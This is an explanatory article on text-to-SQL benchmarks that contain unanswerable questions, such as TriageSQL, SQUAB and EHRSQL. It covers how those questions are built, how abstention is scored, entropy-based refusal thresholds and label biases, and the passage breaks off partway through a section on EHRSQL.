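# Text-to-SQL benchmarks with unanswerable questions, and how models should abstain on them

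## Text-to-SQL, and questions that no query can answer

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of a relational database. It lets people who cannot write SQL get figures from a database. For example, a ward manager types a question, a language model writes the query, and the database runs it and returns the result. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are collections of questions with recorded answers. Most benchmarks are built on the assumption that the database can answer every question, but real users ask many questions that it cannot. If a system responds to those with a query, it returns wrong figures that look just like right ones. The system can instead abstain, which means that it returns no query and either refuses, outputs a null value or explains what is missing.

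A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row describes one thing and each column holds one kind of fact about it. The list of tables and columns, with the links between them, is the schema. Here is an invented hospital database with a single table, called patients:

| patient_id | name | ward | admitted_on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Okafor | Surgery | 2026-04-28 |
| 2 | Lindqvist | Cardiology | 2026-05-03 |
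| 3 | Marchetti | Surgery | 2026-05-11 |
| 4 | Haddad | Cardiology | 2026-05-19 |
| 5 | Novak | Surgery | 2026-05-30 |
| 6 | Reyes | Maternity | 2026-06-02 |

Someone who asks how many patients the hospital admitted in May 2026 needs this query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM patients
WHERE admitted_on BETWEEN '2026-05-01' AND '2026-05-31';
```

The WHERE line keeps the rows with an admission date in May, COUNT(*) counts them, and the result is 4. To write the query, the model had to match "admitted" to the column admitted_on, a step that researchers call schema linking.

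### A wrong answer that runs

Suppose the manager now asks how many patients were discharged in May. The table has no discharge dates. The model, which always produces a query, repeats the one above, and the database again returns 4.

Four is a believable number for a hospital of this size, and the query runs without an error. The database engine checks that the SQL is grammatical and that its tables and columns exist. It would have been safer if the model had made up a column called discharged_on, because the engine would have returned an error. The engine never receives the manager's question, so it can't check whether the query answers it.

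A more sophisticated query would not help either, because a query computes its result only from the stored rows. Two hospitals could have exactly these six rows even if nobody went home in May at the first, while at the second all five patients who had arrived by May 30 were home by the end of the month. Any query returns the same number for both hospitals, so it is wrong for at least one.

*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) reports a real system making this mistake. The test database describes orchestras, and its table of shows records attendance but not capacity. When asked for the average attendance capacity of the shows, the system averaged the attendance column and returned 1326.4. A second model, GPT-4o, had screened both the question and the resulting query, but the wrong answer still got through.

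Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) write in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* that nothing in the result of a wrong query marks it as wrong. The harm depends on who reads the result. An analyst who sees the SQL can notice that it counts admissions. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) focuses on the many users who see only the figure, and on software agents that act on a figure no person has seen. A system that is right 85% of the time is of doubtful use to them, since they can't tell which 15% of its answers are wrong.

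### Defining unanswerable and ambiguous

Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues, in *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!*, gave a formal definition of ambiguity that also covers questions with no answer. Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, extended it to systems that receive background knowledge along with the database. Let q be the question, D the database, K the background knowledge, and S the set of all valid, non-equivalent SQL queries that one can write on D. Then

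f(q, D, K) = { s in S : s correctly answers q on D, given K }.

The question is unanswerable if this set is empty. It is ambiguous if the set holds two or more queries.

Without the word "non-equivalent", nearly every question would count as ambiguous. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible state of the database, not just on its current rows. In the hospital example, one could count patient_id values instead of rows, and the number would always be the same because every patient has an id. *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* (2024) points out that even a clear question can have several equivalent queries. "List recent courses", an example from Sullutrone and colleagues, is ambiguous because "recent" could mean this term or the past two years, and the two readings give different lists. In such cases, a system may do better to ask the user than to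 abstain.

Whether a question is answerable depends just as much on K. Suppose the hospital is a day clinic, and K includes the rule that every patient goes home on the day of admission. The query that counted admissions then correctly answers the question about discharges, even though the question and the rows are the same as before. It therefore makes little sense to call a question unanswerable without specifying both the database and K.

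People disagree about when a query "correctly answers" a question, which the definition leaves open. Floratou and colleagues asked two users to mark the ambiguous questions among the 272 in KaggleDBQA, a smaller text-to-SQL benchmark, and the two agreed on only about 62% of them. The line between ambiguous and unanswerable questions is not sharp either. Sullutrone and colleagues call "What are my courses?" ambiguous when the system does not know who is asking, because each possible user would make one query correct. One could as easily call it unanswerable because a needed fact is missing.

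### Kinds of unanswerable question

People usually picture an unanswerable question as one that needs a missing column, such as discharge dates or attendance capacity. Sometimes the database lacks a link instead, as when it lists doctors and patients but doesn't record who treated whom. Sometimes a column has the right name but means something else. Floratou and colleagues describe a table of singers with a cause of death and a column called year, which holds the year of each singer's first album. A model asked how many singers died of covid in 2021 is likely to filter on that column.

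Other requests are beyond SQL. Lee and colleagues include "Identify the top three significant features that influence attendance", which requires statistical analysis rather than a lookup. *Did You Ask a Good Question?* (2020) defined this class more broadly, including questions that SQL can answer, but only with grammar that text-to-SQL systems of the time did not handle. Those questions are answerable under the formal definition.

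A question can also need knowledge from outside the database. Lee and colleagues give the example "What advantages does diversity bring to an orchestra?", which no realistic addition to the orchestra tables would answer. Sullutrone and colleagues give a milder example, a request for grades "in alphabetic notation" where the database stores numbers. Adding one line to K with the conversion would make it answerable.

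The last kind of question is unrelated to the database, such as a financial question put to a table of personnel records. These questions seem easy to detect. Floratou and colleagues put questions from the Spider benchmark to a database about crime and told the models to flag any that the database could not answer. GPT-3.5 flagged 60% of the questions and GPT-4 flagged all of them. Both models are old, and the test used a single database, but the contrast with the capacity question suggests that near misses are harder to detect, since GPT-4o, a newer model, failed to flag that one.

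Two other situations look similar but need a different response. If the manager asks which patients arrived in December 2025, the correct query returns no rows because nobody did. The empty result is the right answer, and a system that abstains because of it has made a mistake. In the second situation, the manager asks how many surgery patients arrived in May, and the model's query omits the ward filter and returns 4 instead of 2. The question is answerable, but the model got the query wrong. Abstaining would have been better than giving the manager a wrong number, but a better model would have answered correctly.

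### Gold queries and execution accuracy

To score a system automatically, a benchmark needs a recorded answer for each question, called the gold query. This is an SQL query, usually written by a human annotator. Comparing the model's SQL with it word for word would be unfair because the same query can be written in many ways, and Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025) note in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* that no general procedure can decide whether two SQL queries are equivalent. Most benchmarks therefore run both queries and compare the results. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the results match. Evaluators must also decide what counts as a match. *ReToolSQL* (2026), for instance, follows the official procedure of the BIRD benchmark and compares the results as unordered sets of rows.

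The measure can accept a wrong query. In the hospital table, a query that counts the patients outside Cardiology also returns 4, so it would pass as an answer to the question about May admissions. In the development set of Spider, Liu and colleagues found 688 pairs of different questions whose gold queries return identical results on the benchmark's own databases. When they ran the same pairs on several databases per schema, 0.44% still returned identical results. On answers that two SQL experts judged the same way, the original test and this stricter one each matched the experts only 74 to 80% of the time.

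Gold queries can be wrong too. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 examples they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder relative of Spider. These figures are high partly because they count ambiguous questions as errors. After they corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh to first among the 16 they tested. A difference of a few points on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another.

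### Spider and BIRD

The two standard benchmarks are Spider and BIRD, and several later benchmarks with unanswerable questions borrow their databases. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) has 10,181 questions, written by 11 students, over 200 databases in 138 subject areas, with different databases for training and testing. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, which has 12,751 questions over 95 larger and messier databases and supplies background knowledge with the questions that need it. When BIRD came out, GPT-4 scored 54.89% on its test set, compared with 92.96% for people. The strongest published result in the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) is 81.67%.

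Both teams deliberately excluded unanswerable questions. Yu and colleagues ruled out vague questions and those that need knowledge from outside the database, so an annotator could not ask for "the most popular class" and had to ask for the class that the most students were taking. They recognized that real users ask vague questions, but left the problem to later work. For BIRD, Li and colleagues also had experts change any question whose gold query returned nothing, until the query returned a result. An empty result on BIRD is therefore a good sign that the query is wrong. A system that applies this rule to real users' questions will reject correct queries, such as one about a month with no activity.

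### Why abstaining earns nothing

A single accuracy figure is not enough to describe a system that can abstain. Coverage is the share of questions for which the system returns a query, and risk is the share of those queries that are wrong. A false refusal is an abstention on an answerable question. The table below compares two invented systems on 100 questions, 80 of them answerable. Both use the same model, but one always returns a query and the other abstains when its confidence is low.

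| | Always answers | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right queries | 64 | 60 |
| Wrong queries on answerable questions | 16 | 10 |
| Queries on unanswerable questions (all wrong) | 20 | 5 |
| False refusals | 0 | 10 |
| Correct abstentions | 0 | 15 |
| Coverage | 100% | 75% |
| Risk | 36% | 20% |
| Execution accuracy on the 80 answerable questions | 80% | 75% |

A perfect system would answer only 80% of the questions, so full coverage is not the goal here. Definitions of risk also vary. Liu and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions, including those the system abstains on, which would make the cautious system's risk 15% instead of 20%.

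Most managers would probably prefer the cautious system, but a benchmark with only the 80 answerable questions ranks it second. The benchmark leaves out the system's 15 correct abstentions and gives its false refusals zero, the same score as wrong queries. Renggli and colleagues observe that the usual metrics mark a missing query as incorrect. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining, so a developer who wants a high leaderboard rank has no reason to let the system abstain.

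Lee and colleagues' results on answerable questions alone show how large the effect can be. GPT-3.5 reached an execution accuracy of 81.5% on questions about flights when it answered every one. When the system returned a query only if five attempts all agreed, execution accuracy fell to 34.5%. Their published scores imply that risk also fell, from 18.5% to about 8%, while coverage dropped to about 37%. That is a large loss of answers, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Execution accuracy ignores that harm, while Lee and colleagues' reliability score accounts for it with a penalty for each wrong query.

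## TriageSQL: making questions unanswerable by deleting columns

Spider and similar benchmarks contain thousands of answerable questions, and the easiest way to get unanswerable ones is to delete the data those questions need. *TriageSQL* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) did this on a large scale and was the first benchmark devoted to unanswerable questions. A model receives a question and a list of column names and has to put the question into one of five classes. It never writes SQL, so the benchmark measures only whether the model can recognize a bad question.

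Their paper, *Did You Ask a Good Question?*, puts the size at 390,000 questions from some 20 existing datasets, although the counts it lists add up to about 474,000. The five classes are these:

| Class | Example | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | "But they say they don't have any human side effects, hum!" | Small talk and web searches, each paired with a random schema |
| Missing information | "Which nation is Danilo Di Luca from?", with the nation column deleted | Text-to-SQL questions with columns deleted |
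| Ambiguous | "Who is the coach of UCLA?", where the table has a season coach and an interim head coach | Questions that annotators marked as ambiguous |
| Beyond SQL | "Who is the first away team on the chart?" | Sentences describing tables, and questions about row order |
| Answerable | "How many drivers are there?" | Spider, WikiSQL and other text-to-SQL datasets |

About three quarters of the answerable questions come from WikiSQL, a large collection of questions about single Wikipedia tables. The team also created more ambiguous questions by making clear ones vaguer, for instance by changing "away team" to "team" where the table also had a home team, or "15" to "around 15". Two students who knew SQL then picked 500 good examples of each class for the test set, and two others checked them.

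### Deleting used and unused columns

In the invented hospital table, the gold query for how many patients arrived in May 2026 filters on one column, admitted_on. If that column is deleted, the query no longer runs, and the same question moves from "answerable" to "missing information". Zhang and colleagues did this automatically, deleting at random one to three of the columns that each gold query uses. About 30% of the "missing information" class came from HybridQA, a dataset whose questions need both a table and a passage of text. For those questions, they withheld the passage.

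If only unanswerable questions come with schemas with columns removed, a model trained on such data could score well by learning to spot incomplete schemas, without matching the question to the table. For example, a table of patients with no names or dates looks incomplete regardless of the question.

The team therefore added a control. They took other answerable questions and deleted one to three columns that the gold query does *not* use, keeping the label "answerable". In the hospital table, they could delete the ward column, and the query about May would still run and return 4. With both kinds of deletion in the data, a missing column no longer shows that a question is unanswerable, so the model has to work out whether the question needs that column.

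### How a 2020 model scored

As a baseline, the team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on up to 10,000 questions per class. They scored it with F1, which combines two rates. Precision (P) is the share of the questions the model assigns to a class that really belong there. Recall (R) is the share of the class's questions that the model finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is low whenever either rate is low. For missing-information questions P was 0.69 and R was 0.45, which gives 2 × 0.69 × 0.45 / 1.14 = 0.54. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes.

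| Class | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond SQL | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Unrelated | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Missing information | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Answerable | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Ambiguous | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The low precision on answerable questions is worrying. The rates imply that the model called about 1,050 of the 2,500 test questions answerable, and about 640 of those were not. A text-to-SQL system that used this model as its filter would have written queries for nearly a third of the unanswerable questions.

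The model found only 9% of the ambiguous questions, but it had just 956 of them to train on. Zhang and colleagues' notes with the released data list 48,592 ambiguous training questions and a higher F1 of 0.43, with a macro F1 of 0.66. This suggests that the earlier F1 of 0.17 was partly due to a shortage of examples. The score of 0.92 for questions beyond SQL probably overstates how well the model identifies them. More than 90% of the source material for that class consists of statements rather than questions, and a model can recognize a statement from its wording without looking at the schema.

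On development data without the control, the model's F1 on missing-information questions was 0.74 and its recall was 0.64. With the control included, F1 fell to 0.49 and recall to 0.41. F1 on answerable questions also fell, from 0.78 to 0.63. So a good part of the model's apparent skill at noticing missing information depended on the answerable questions all having undamaged schemas.

This casts some doubt on an experiment that Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2020) reported in *Photon*, three months before TriageSQL. They made 5,330 unanswerable questions from Spider, some by deleting columns and others by changing the question, for example from "How many conductors are there?" to "How many soloists are there?" Their detector classified 87.6% of questions correctly, while always guessing "answerable" would have scored 63%. They filtered out questions whose style gave them away, but they don't mention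 deleting unused columns, so their detector may have benefited from the gaps.

All these scores are from 2020, so they are weak evidence of what a current model can do. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 87 to 88% on TriageSQL data, but it reduces the five classes to a choice between answering and refusing, which is an easier task.

### What users of a real product asked

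Column deletion is useful only if real users often ask for columns that don't exist. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Know What I don’t Know*, had a rare chance to check, because they could study a commercial text-to-SQL product. They collected about 3,000 questions on which the product had failed, covering more than 30 tables, and sorted them by hand. Nearly 20% were ambiguous or unanswerable, and these fell into six categories:

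| Category | Share of the problem questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous column | 45% | The "top rating" movie, where three columns hold ratings |
| Ambiguous value | 10% | Licence dates for Jack, who appears as both an engineer and a constructor |
| Missing column | 30% | Model names, from a table of car brands and sales |
| Missing value | 7% | The number of private hospitals, where no row has that category |
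| Missing formula | 6% | China's balance of trade, from a table of imports and exports |
| Out of scope | 2% | A bar chart |

Missing columns make up two thirds of the unanswerable questions, which is a point in favour of deleting columns. But the sample can't show how often users ask such questions, because it leaves out every question the product answered. Some of the labels are also debatable. SQL can subtract imports from exports, so the question about the balance of trade has a correct query, and the product only lacked the formula. Zero could be the right answer to the question about private hospitals.

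About 95% of the problem questions were unintentional. Users had not read the table carefully or had left out a word that seemed obvious to them. Wang and colleagues found that users could fix 90% of these questions once they saw an explanation of what was wrong, so an explanation was more helpful than a bare refusal would have been.

### Finding the word that has no column

To train a model that gives such explanations, Wang and colleagues generated about 23,000 counterfactual examples, which are altered copies of answerable examples from WikiSQL and another set of questions about Wikipedia tables. For an unanswerable example, they deleted one column that the gold query uses. "What is the score where record is 0–2?" has no answer once the score column is gone. For an ambiguous example, they replaced the column with two similar ones, such as "Our Score" and "Opponent Score". *PRACTIQ* (2024),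 a later benchmark built around conversations, also replaces columns this way. Wang and colleagues altered the tables rather than the questions because tables have a fixed structure, which a program can change without producing bad English. The method covers only missing and ambiguous columns, which account for 75% of the problem questions in their study.

Their detector, DTE (short for "Detecting-Then-Explaining"), gives every word of a question one of five labels. A word can refer to a column, refer to a value, be ambiguous, be unanswerable, or do none of these. Training such a model normally takes word-by-word labels from human annotators, but Wang and colleagues obtained them from the gold queries:

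1. The gold query shows which columns and values the question needs, and DTE learns to predict them from the question and the table.
2. It then works out which words in the question point to each of those columns and values.
3. These links serve as training labels for the part of the model that labels words.

When DTE marks "model name" as unanswerable, the system uses a template to reply that the phrase "cannot be mapped to any concepts in your table", so the user knows which words to change.

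Wang and colleagues tested DTE on generated examples and on the 3,000 real questions kept out of training. They compared it with a program that matches words in the question to column names and values by spelling, and with ETA, an earlier model for linking words to columns. The table gives accuracy on the words that should be labeled unanswerable.

| | Generated examples | Real questions |
|---|---|---|
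| Word matching | 60.7% | 43.6% |
| ETA | 71.4% | 54.8% |
| DTE | 80.3% | 70.2% |

DTE is clearly the best of the three and loses the least on real questions. It dropped ten points on unanswerable words, but its accuracy on words that refer to an existing column fell further, from 89.4% to 71.4%, because the real questions were harder overall.

These scores are for individual words, so they don't directly measure how often a system would abstain correctly. In a sample of DTE's remaining errors on generated examples, 55% were cases where it marked too many or too few words. A system that abstains whenever any word is marked unanswerable would often still have abstained correctly in those cases. But the results include no rate of false refusals, so a developer can't tell how many answerable questions DTE would reject. Wang and colleagues also had no equivalent of TriageSQL's control. All their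 answerable training questions kept their original tables, so DTE could have learned to associate odd-looking tables with unanswerable questions.

### Building tests for any table

Deletion needs a stock of questions with gold queries, which a company usually doesn't have for its own database. Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti (2025), in *SQUAB*, get around this by inventing a column instead of deleting one. Their program needs only a table. Given a table of customers with an id, name, age and region, it proceeds as follows:

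1. A language model invents a plausible column that the table lacks, such as customer_segment, and says what type of data it would hold.
2. The program fills in query templates for the table and puts the invented column into them, using the data type to avoid nonsense such as the average of a category. One result is a query that counts customer segments by region.
3. It tries to run each query and discards any that works.
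4. A language model turns each remaining query into a question, here "How many customer segments exist per region?"

The program makes two other kinds of unanswerable question in much the same way. One kind asks for a score whose formula the database does not define, and the other asks for a forecast. Generating 513 unanswerable questions about a company database cost only $7.67. A domain expert at another company rated eight questions from each category for naturalness, correctness and the match between question and query, and 88% of the ratings were "high". This is encouraging, but the sample was small and had only one rater.

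Papicchio and colleagues told four models to reply "NOT ANSWERABLE" when a question couldn't be answered. For questions that needed columns missing from the company database, GPT-4o-mini gave that reply 41% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 28%, while two Llama 3.1 models never did. When the team had GPT-4o write unanswerable questions without the steps above, GPT-4o-mini caught 87% of them. The same model can therefore look poor or fairly good on the same database, depending on how the questions were written. All four models date from 2024. The measure counts only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

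### Are the labels right?

Deletion is appealing because it seems to determine each question's label, but it does so only for the control questions, whose gold queries still run after the deletion. For the supposedly unanswerable questions, it shows only that the gold query no longer works, and another query may give the same answer.

This flaw appears in an example that Wang and colleagues print, which asks how many hectares of land there are in Kaxholmen, a Swedish town. The question is labelled unanswerable because the table has no area column, but the table still has the population and the number of inhabitants per square kilometre. Dividing the population by the density gives the area in square kilometres, and multiplying by 100 gives hectares. The benchmark would mark a model wrong for writing this correct query. The same would happen if someone deleted patient_id from the hospital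 table and the gold query counted its values, since counting rows is equivalent.

It is hard to say how common such errors are. TriageSQL's test set should contain few, since four people looked at it, but nobody checked its training data in the same way. SQUAB's rule of discarding queries that run doesn't catch these errors, because a query that names a missing column fails even if the table holds the same information under another name.

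Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) check their deletions more carefully in *TrustDABench*. They delete columns, values or whole files from spreadsheet and CSV tasks, where a model writes code rather than SQL. A second language model then searches the remaining data for any other reliable way to get the answer, and human experts vote on the candidates that pass. The experts rejected about 14% of these, a figure that also covers files altered in ways that should leave the answer unchanged. Even a careful automatic procedure therefore lets through a noticeable number of bad examples.

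The results also show that deletion is still a hard test. Shi and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a full refusal with the right reason, half a point for noticing the problem but answering anyway, and nothing otherwise. Eight models, most of them from 2026, averaged 16.5% on tasks with deleted information. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 24.2% over all the unanswerable tasks, which also include tables with contradictory entries. Warning the models about damaged data raised their scores, but they stayed low. Spreadsheet analysis is not text-to-SQL, and these models had much more freedom in how to reach an answer. Still, RoBERTa's trouble with missing columns was evidently not just a weakness of small, old models.

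### Questions written with the column in view

A more serious objection to deletion is that the wording of a question can reveal that a column is missing. Yu and colleagues let Spider's annotators see the schema and contents of every table while they wrote, and people who can see a column called "nation" tend to use the word "nation". Once the column is deleted, that word matches nothing in the schema, and a model can detect the mismatch without understanding much. A ward manager who has never seen the schema may ask who "went home" in May, and that wording gives no such clue.

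Other researchers have tried to remove this overlap from answerable questions. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Style Prompting for Text-to-SQL* (2023) describes Spider-Realistic, a set of 508 Spider questions reworded to avoid column names, on the grounds that real questions rarely contain them. The annotators for *KaggleDBQA* (2021) saw descriptions of the columns instead of their original names. Deleting the columns that questions like these rely on would make a fairer test than doing so for ordinary Spider questions.

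The word-matching program that Wang and colleagues tested did 17 points worse on real questions than on generated ones for unanswerable words, but only 6 points worse for words that refer to an existing column. We would expect this if generated questions make missing columns easier to spot, but the evidence is indirect because the real questions came from different tables and were all ones that the product had got wrong.

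Deletion also limits what the questions can be about. Every deleted column held data that the database's designer chose to record and an annotator chose to ask about. People who don't know the database ask for things that no designer planned for. Zhang and colleagues recognized this gap and listed collecting naturally occurring questions as future work.

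## EHRSQL: unanswerable questions from hospital staff

For *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) polled the staff of a Korean hospital, who had never seen the database schema, and turned their replies into a benchmark of about 24,400 questions. EHR stands for "electronic health record", the database where a hospital keeps its admissions, diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. Other researchers have often reused the benchmark, and *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024) describes a competition based on it.

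### Polling the staff

In February 2021, EHRSQL surveyed doctors, nurses, insurance reviewers and records staff at Konyang University Hospital about what they often look up in patient records. They phrased each request as if talking to a smart speaker, without seeing a database schema. The 222 respondents submitted 1,742 requests.

The team sorted the requests by hand. They merged those that differed only in wording into templates with slots, such as "What is the intake method of {drug_name}?", and added variants, for instance by replacing a lab test with a prescription. This gave them 174 answerable templates. Other requests needed outside knowledge, went beyond the schema or were too vague, and the team turned these into 56 templates that they labeled unanswerable. Typical subjects are the side effects of a drug, a patient's next appointment, consent forms and diagnoses from other departments.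 Some of these questions are really ambiguous, because the team gave vague requests the same label as the rest.

The questions are more realistic than SQUAB's questions about invented columns, since hospital staff wanted to know the answers. But the poll came with examples of what not to ask, such as questions that need outside knowledge or questions about the reasons behind a clinical decision. These examples probably kept out many unanswerable questions that staff would otherwise have sent in, so the poll can't show how common such questions are.

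### Korean questions and American databases

The team matched the templates to two public databases of American intensive-care patients. MIMIC-III covers more than 40,000 patients at one hospital, and eICU covers patients from many hospitals. Four graduate students spent five months writing the gold queries for both databases.

The change of database affects which questions count as unanswerable. Staff at Konyang can probably find a patient's phone number or next appointment in their own system, but questions about these are unanswerable in the benchmark because MIMIC-III does not hold such data.

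In other cases, the team changed the database to suit the questions. Insurance reviewers had asked about costs, so the team added a cost table and filled it with random amounts. MIMIC-III does not record when a patient was diagnosed, so the team used the time of admission. Questions about diagnosis times are therefore answerable only because of a rule the team chose. In the formal definition, this rule is part of the background knowledge K, and a hospital with a different rule would need a different gold query.

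Hospital staff often ask about time. About 93% of the gold queries in EHRSQL use a date or time column, compared with 13% in Spider. To give phrases like "last month" a fixed meaning, EHRSQL moves all the records to the years 2100 to 2105 and sets the current time to the last minute of 2105.

A program then filled the slots with values from the databases. People had written roughly 21 rewordings of each template, and crowd workers checked additional ones generated by language models. The program kept a question only if its gold query returned a non-empty result, so an empty result from a model's query is a sign of a mistake, as on BIRD.

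The training set contains only answerable questions, but 33% of the questions are unanswerable in both the test set and the validation set, which developers use for tuning. The team chose that share, so it is not an estimate of what staff ask. EHRSQL leaves unanswerable questions out of training because developers cannot foresee every such question, and a system should handle ones unlike those it was trained on. The answerable questions are much more familiar, since all 174 templates appear in training, though with different wording.

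### Scoring with F1

Lee and colleagues score systems with F1, the combination of precision and recall that TriageSQL also uses. They report two versions. F1_ans measures how well the system picks out the answerable questions, and F1_exe also requires its queries to return the right results. For F1_exe,

precision = right queries / all questions answered

recall = right queries / all answerable questions.

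For F1_ans, the top of both fractions is the number of answerable questions that the system answered, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, 67 of them answerable. The system answers 63 of the answerable questions, 60 of them correctly, and also answers 7 of the unanswerable ones. It has answered 70 questions in total, so its precision for F1_exe is 60/70, or 85.7%, and its recall is 60/67, or 89.6%, which gives an F1_exe of 87.6. Its F1_ans is higher, at 92.0, because that metric does not penalize the three wrong queries on answerable questions.

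F1 has no setting for how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. Let C be the number of right queries, A the number of questions answered and N the number of answerable questions. The formula then simplifies to

F1_exe = 2C / (A + N).

The next table compares the system above with two other invented systems on the same 100 questions.

| | Cautious system | System above | Bold system |
|---|---|---|---|
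| Right queries | 55 | 60 | 62 |
| Wrong queries | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Precision | 93.2% | 85.7% | 83.8% |
| Recall | 82.1% | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| F1_exe | 87.3 | 87.6 | 87.9 |

The bold system ranks first, although it returns three times as many wrong answers as the cautious one. A hospital that used the answers to treat patients would probably rank the cautious system first.

The formula also determines when guessing raises the score. An extra query with probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 whenever p is more than half the current F1. For a system at 87.6, that threshold is about 44%, so a developer who tunes for F1_exe should let the system return some queries that are more likely wrong than right. Lee and colleagues later fixed this in TrustSQL with a reliability score that has an adjustable penalty.

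### Abstaining when one token is uncertain

The team's baseline system is T5-base, a small language model that they trained on the answerable questions. Like other language models, it writes a query one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided the model is:

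H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, H is 0 if one token has all the probability, 0.06 if two tokens split it 99 to 1, and 0.69 if they split it evenly.

The system abstains if the highest token entropy in the query exceeds a threshold. The highest value is more useful than the average because one wrong column name makes the whole query wrong, even if the model was confident about every other token. In the invented hospital, a model counting May's discharges must write some column name after WHERE. If its probability is split between admitted_on and something else, the entropy there is high and the system abstains. If the model is confident in admitted_on, the system returns the wrong count of 4.

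The threshold can be very strict. The sample command in the project's code repository, *EHRSQL* (glee4810, 2022), sets it to 0.149. With natural logarithms and two competing tokens, the system abstains if the model's top choice for any token has a probability below about 96.5%.

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the threshold from the validation set. One was to split the entropies into two clusters and put the threshold at the border. The other was to put it at the 67th percentile, so that the system abstains on the 33% of questions with the highest entropy. These are the results on the MIMIC-III test set:

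| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1_exe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 95.4 | 76.6 |
| Border between clusters | 75.0 | 94.8 | 83.8 |
| 67th percentile | 88.8 | 91.1 | 89.9 |

For every 100 questions, a system without a threshold therefore returns about 64 right queries and 36 wrong ones, while the percentile threshold leaves about 61 right and 8 wrong. The threshold is well worth using, since it removes about 28 wrong queries and only about three right ones. On eICU, the gain was nearly the same, from 76.5 to 89.5.

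However, the team chose the 67th percentile because they knew that 33% of the questions were unanswerable. A hospital does not know what percentage of its own questions are unanswerable. If only 3 in 100 were, and the system still refused the 33 most uncertain, it would refuse at least 30 answerable questions. The clustering method does not use this percentage, and it achieved just over half of the gain.

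Some of the remaining errors look like the orchestra example. One question asked how long it took to insert a venous catheter in patient 31854. The database doesn't record this, so the model subtracted the patient's admission time from the discharge time, and the system returned 8.6, the length of the hospital stay in days. A nurse who sees only the number could easily take it for minutes.

### Unanswerable or just unfamiliar?

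EHRSQL also tested a version of T5 that received the schema along with each question. It did slightly worse, with an F1_exe of 89.1. The best baseline therefore never saw a list of tables and columns, and learned about the database only from its training questions. Because it can't check whether a column exists, it can only be less certain when a question differs from those in training.

This works well on EHRSQL because the training set contains every kind of answerable question and none of the unanswerable ones. Real users would also ask new kinds of answerable questions, and the system might refuse those too.

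Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, used the highest entropy to decide when T5-large, a bigger version of the model, should abstain. On EHRSQL, false refusals lowered execution accuracy only from 68.7% to 65.4%. On a corrected version of Spider, split so that the test queries had structures missing from the training set, they lowered it from 69.0% to 22.9%. The second result has a standard deviation of 24 points, so the exact size of the drop means little, but false refusals were clearly a much bigger problem there than on EHRSQL. The paper also found that entropy catches unanswerable questions more readily than wrong queries for answerable questions.

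A milder version of the problem appeared in TrustSQL, which reused EHRSQL's questions and removed some query structures from the training data. With an entropy threshold, execution accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 86.8% to 77.6%. In the original benchmark, the percentile threshold had lowered recall by about four points.

### Phrases that give the questions away

A system can also do well on EHRSQL by recognizing particular words. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Detecting Unanswerable Questions in EHRSQL*, counted the words and short phrases in the MIMIC-III questions. Two of EHRSQL's own authors were on the team. The validation set has 760 answerable and 362 unanswerable questions, and some phrases occur almost exclusively in the unanswerable ones:

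| Word or phrase | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| department | 1 | 39 |
| you | 1 | 33 |
| appointment | 0 | 25 |
| can | 0 | 23 |
| phone number | 0 | 19 |
| side effects | 0 | 18 |
| outpatient schedule | 0 | 18 |

Some of these may not be flaws. MIMIC-III has no phone numbers, so a system that refuses every question about them is correct unless someone adds that column. But the words "can" and "you" are unrelated to what the database holds, and a nurse could begin almost any question with "Can you tell me".

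Yang and colleagues built a filter that refuses any question with a telltale phrase. A single word counts as telltale if it is at least 8 times as common in unanswerable validation questions as in answerable ones. The limit is 10 times for two-word phrases and 4 times for three-word phrases. Questions that pass the filter go on to an ordinary confidence check, based either on the highest entropy or on the beam score. The beam score is the average log probability of the tokens in the query,

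(1/t) Σ log p(token),

for a query of t tokens, so a low score means that the model was unsure overall.

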